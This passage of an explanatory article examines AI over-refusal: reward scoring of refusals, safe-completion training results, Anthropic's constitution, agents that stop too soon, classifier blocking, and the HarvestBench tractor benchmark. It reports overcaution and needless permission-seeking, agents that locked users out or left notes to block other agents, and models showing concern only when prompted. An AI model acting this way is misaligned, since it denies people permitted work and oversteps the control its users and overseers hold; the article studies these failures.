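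| Flat refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If only safety counts, both refusals score highest. If helpfulness and safety are multiplied, the general explanation scores highest and the flat refusal earns as little as the dangerous instructions. That tie is a weakness because, when no safe answer exists, only the partial credit for a well-explained refusal rewards refusing. The product can also score mild violations too highly. A reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than any reply in the table.

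Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse unsafe requests and another to give safe completions, with no other differences in training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model's replies were safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe replies, its helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4 was slightly higher for benign and ambiguous requests and more than a point higher for malicious ones. People who compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time.

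The results are good evidence that refusing is not the only safe reply, but weaker evidence of a way to fix over-refusal. The helpfulness scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2, so much of the large gain on malicious requests could come from more informative refusals. Over-refusal occurs on benign requests, where the gain was small.

The method also seems to make the remaining mistakes less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders classed 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, these two models differ in much more than their safety training. In the controlled pair, safe completions raised helpfulness on the same prompts by about half a point with no loss of safety. Some later work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps more of the older approach. It still has the model either answer or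 refuse, but adjusts the model's internal activity so that refusals include an explanation and alternatives.

### A written policy on unhelpfulness

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of overcaution are as real as those of harm. They describe direct drawbacks, such as users not getting information they need, and indirect ones, such as a weaker case that safe AI can also be useful. Their examples of overcaution include refusing over very unlikely harms, adding needless warnings, and doing a weaker version of the task without saying so.

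Anthropic's guidelines for Claude suggest imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message. Claude should answer a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, because most senders are curious or worried about safety, and the few with bad intentions would learn little they couldn't easily find elsewhere. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous gas. This way, Claude sets a policy for everyone who might plausibly ask instead of guessing one person's motives.

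It's hard to tell how much the constitution has affected refusals. According to the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5, the model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still handling harmful requests well. But Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did and also refused harmless ones more often. Neither comparison separates the constitution's effect from other changes in training.

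### Agents that stop too soon

An agent that carries out a long task with tools has more ways to do too little. It can ask permission for every small step, which Askell and Carlsmith list as a fault. Tests that grade a single reply can't detect this, because each request may look reasonable by itself. If an agent needs 30 steps and waits 10 minutes for approval at each one, the task takes five hours longer.

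Penalizing questions could easily worsen the opposite failure, in which a model answers when it shouldn't. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or meaningless. Between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time, the models gave a substantive answer when they should have asked, declined or deferred. Instructing them to seek clarification helped only one of the four. As with refusals, training has to teach an agent when a question is worth asking, and a drop in the total number of questions is a poor measure of whether it has learned that.

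Agents can also abandon tasks because of safeguards outside the model. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 alongside classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports very little over-refusal by the model on its standard safety topics, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of long tasks. The system flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. A low refusal rate in conversation is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will finish its work.

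Refusing a request sometimes does harm. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow down security teams responding to an attack, while the attackers use models without restrictions. Bianco is a practitioner at the security company Cisco Talos and does not measure the delay. But the mechanism is plausible, since an intruder keeps working while the defender looks for another tool.

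*AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) describes agents that went beyond stopping work and locked users out of their own systems or wrote notes to prevent other agents from completing a task. These agents changed their surroundings to block the unwanted task, as the kitchen robot did when it shut the cat out. hadad recommends that an agent instead stop, say that it has stopped, and leave decisions such as banning an account to the company that provides the agent. This keeps refusal close to a true no-op, which someone can reverse by giving the task to another agent.

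### Paying to spare animals

Refusal tests measure what a model is willing to write, while *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much fuel an agent will give up to avoid harm. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel, swerve, which usually used 2 units, or leave the pasture, which used much more. Each tractor had more than enough fuel to spare every animal. If the program couldn't read a model's reply, the tractor drove on, so a model couldn't spare the animal by failing to choose.

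Each model played 30 shifts with instructions that said the team would be scored on three things, including morality, which was not defined. It played another 30 with instructions that did not mention morality. The table shows how often the models drove over animals and, for comparison, hay bales.

| Model | Animals, morality mentioned | Animals, morality not mentioned | Hay bales, morality mentioned |
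|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | Not comparable | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

All nine models avoided at least 99% of rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls and the prices. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most crops and killed only 3 animals in 712 encounters, so sparing animals didn't require a poor harvest. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly everything, including hay bales, so its low rate of killing animals may reflect general caution more than concern for them.

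Six models in the upper part of the table have results for both conditions, and all six reason before acting. They spared most animals when the instructions mentioned morality and killed most of them when the instructions did not. Haiku 4.5 described a pig as "a living creature" when morality was mentioned and as "just an obstacle" when it wasn't. A model can therefore express concern for animals when the instructions invite it and show almost none while doing an ordinary job. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor, but even with morality in its instructions, it drove over about 17% of the animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when swerving used 8.

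When the instructions left out four points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, the rate fell to about 3% for Sonnet 5 and 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding neutral text of the same length did not raise it again, so the content of the four points seems to have weakened the moral instruction. With reasoning switched off, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of the animals even when the instructions mentioned morality.

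*HarvestBench* is a game, and a model might treat real animals differently. The benchmark also didn't measure the same models' refusals, so it can't show how closely a model's caution in conversation is related to its caution in action. But it is strong evidence that neither expressions of concern nor a moral instruction guarantees careful action. Claude Opus 5 is missing from the results because a content filter left 26.5% of its encounters with animals unanswered. In those encounters, a safeguard against harmful output prevented the model from choosing to spare the animal.

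### When misuse could be catastrophic

Refusing too often can still be better than refusing too rarely when a single harmful answer could be disastrous. If one user in a million could turn an answer into a weapon that kills a million people, each answer causes one death on average, and hardly any benefit to the other users could justify that. Askell and Carlsmith accept this reasoning and say some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one requester in a million would misuse them. They forbid serious help with weapons of mass destruction outright, partly because a firm rule is harder to argue away than a case-by-case judgment.

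Askell and Carlsmith's absolute prohibitions restrict what Claude does but don't require it to stop others from causing the same harm, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. This means Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's biological attack. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that this result is unattractive, but accept it for the sake of predictable behaviour. They rely on the rest of the document to discourage refusal in ordinary cases.

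The same reasoning supports strict classifiers. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and said that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign requests. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends a similar trade-off for the earlier Fable 5, whose classifiers send perhaps 5% of a typical user's requests to Opus. Without the classifiers, Anthropic would not have released the model, and users would have had Opus for every request. Sending a request to a weaker model is also a better default than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer.

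Refusals affect some users much more than others, which that average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company found Fable 5 refusing nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist may get little benefit from the stronger model. Refusing also protects people less when other models will answer. Someone Claude refuses can try DeepSeek R1, which refused nothing with the standard wording of *RefusalBench* and less than a third of the time with any other wording. The argument for refusing is therefore strongest when a model can give dangerous help that freely available models can't. It is weak for the benign questions in that test, which Opus 4.7 refused nine times out of ten.
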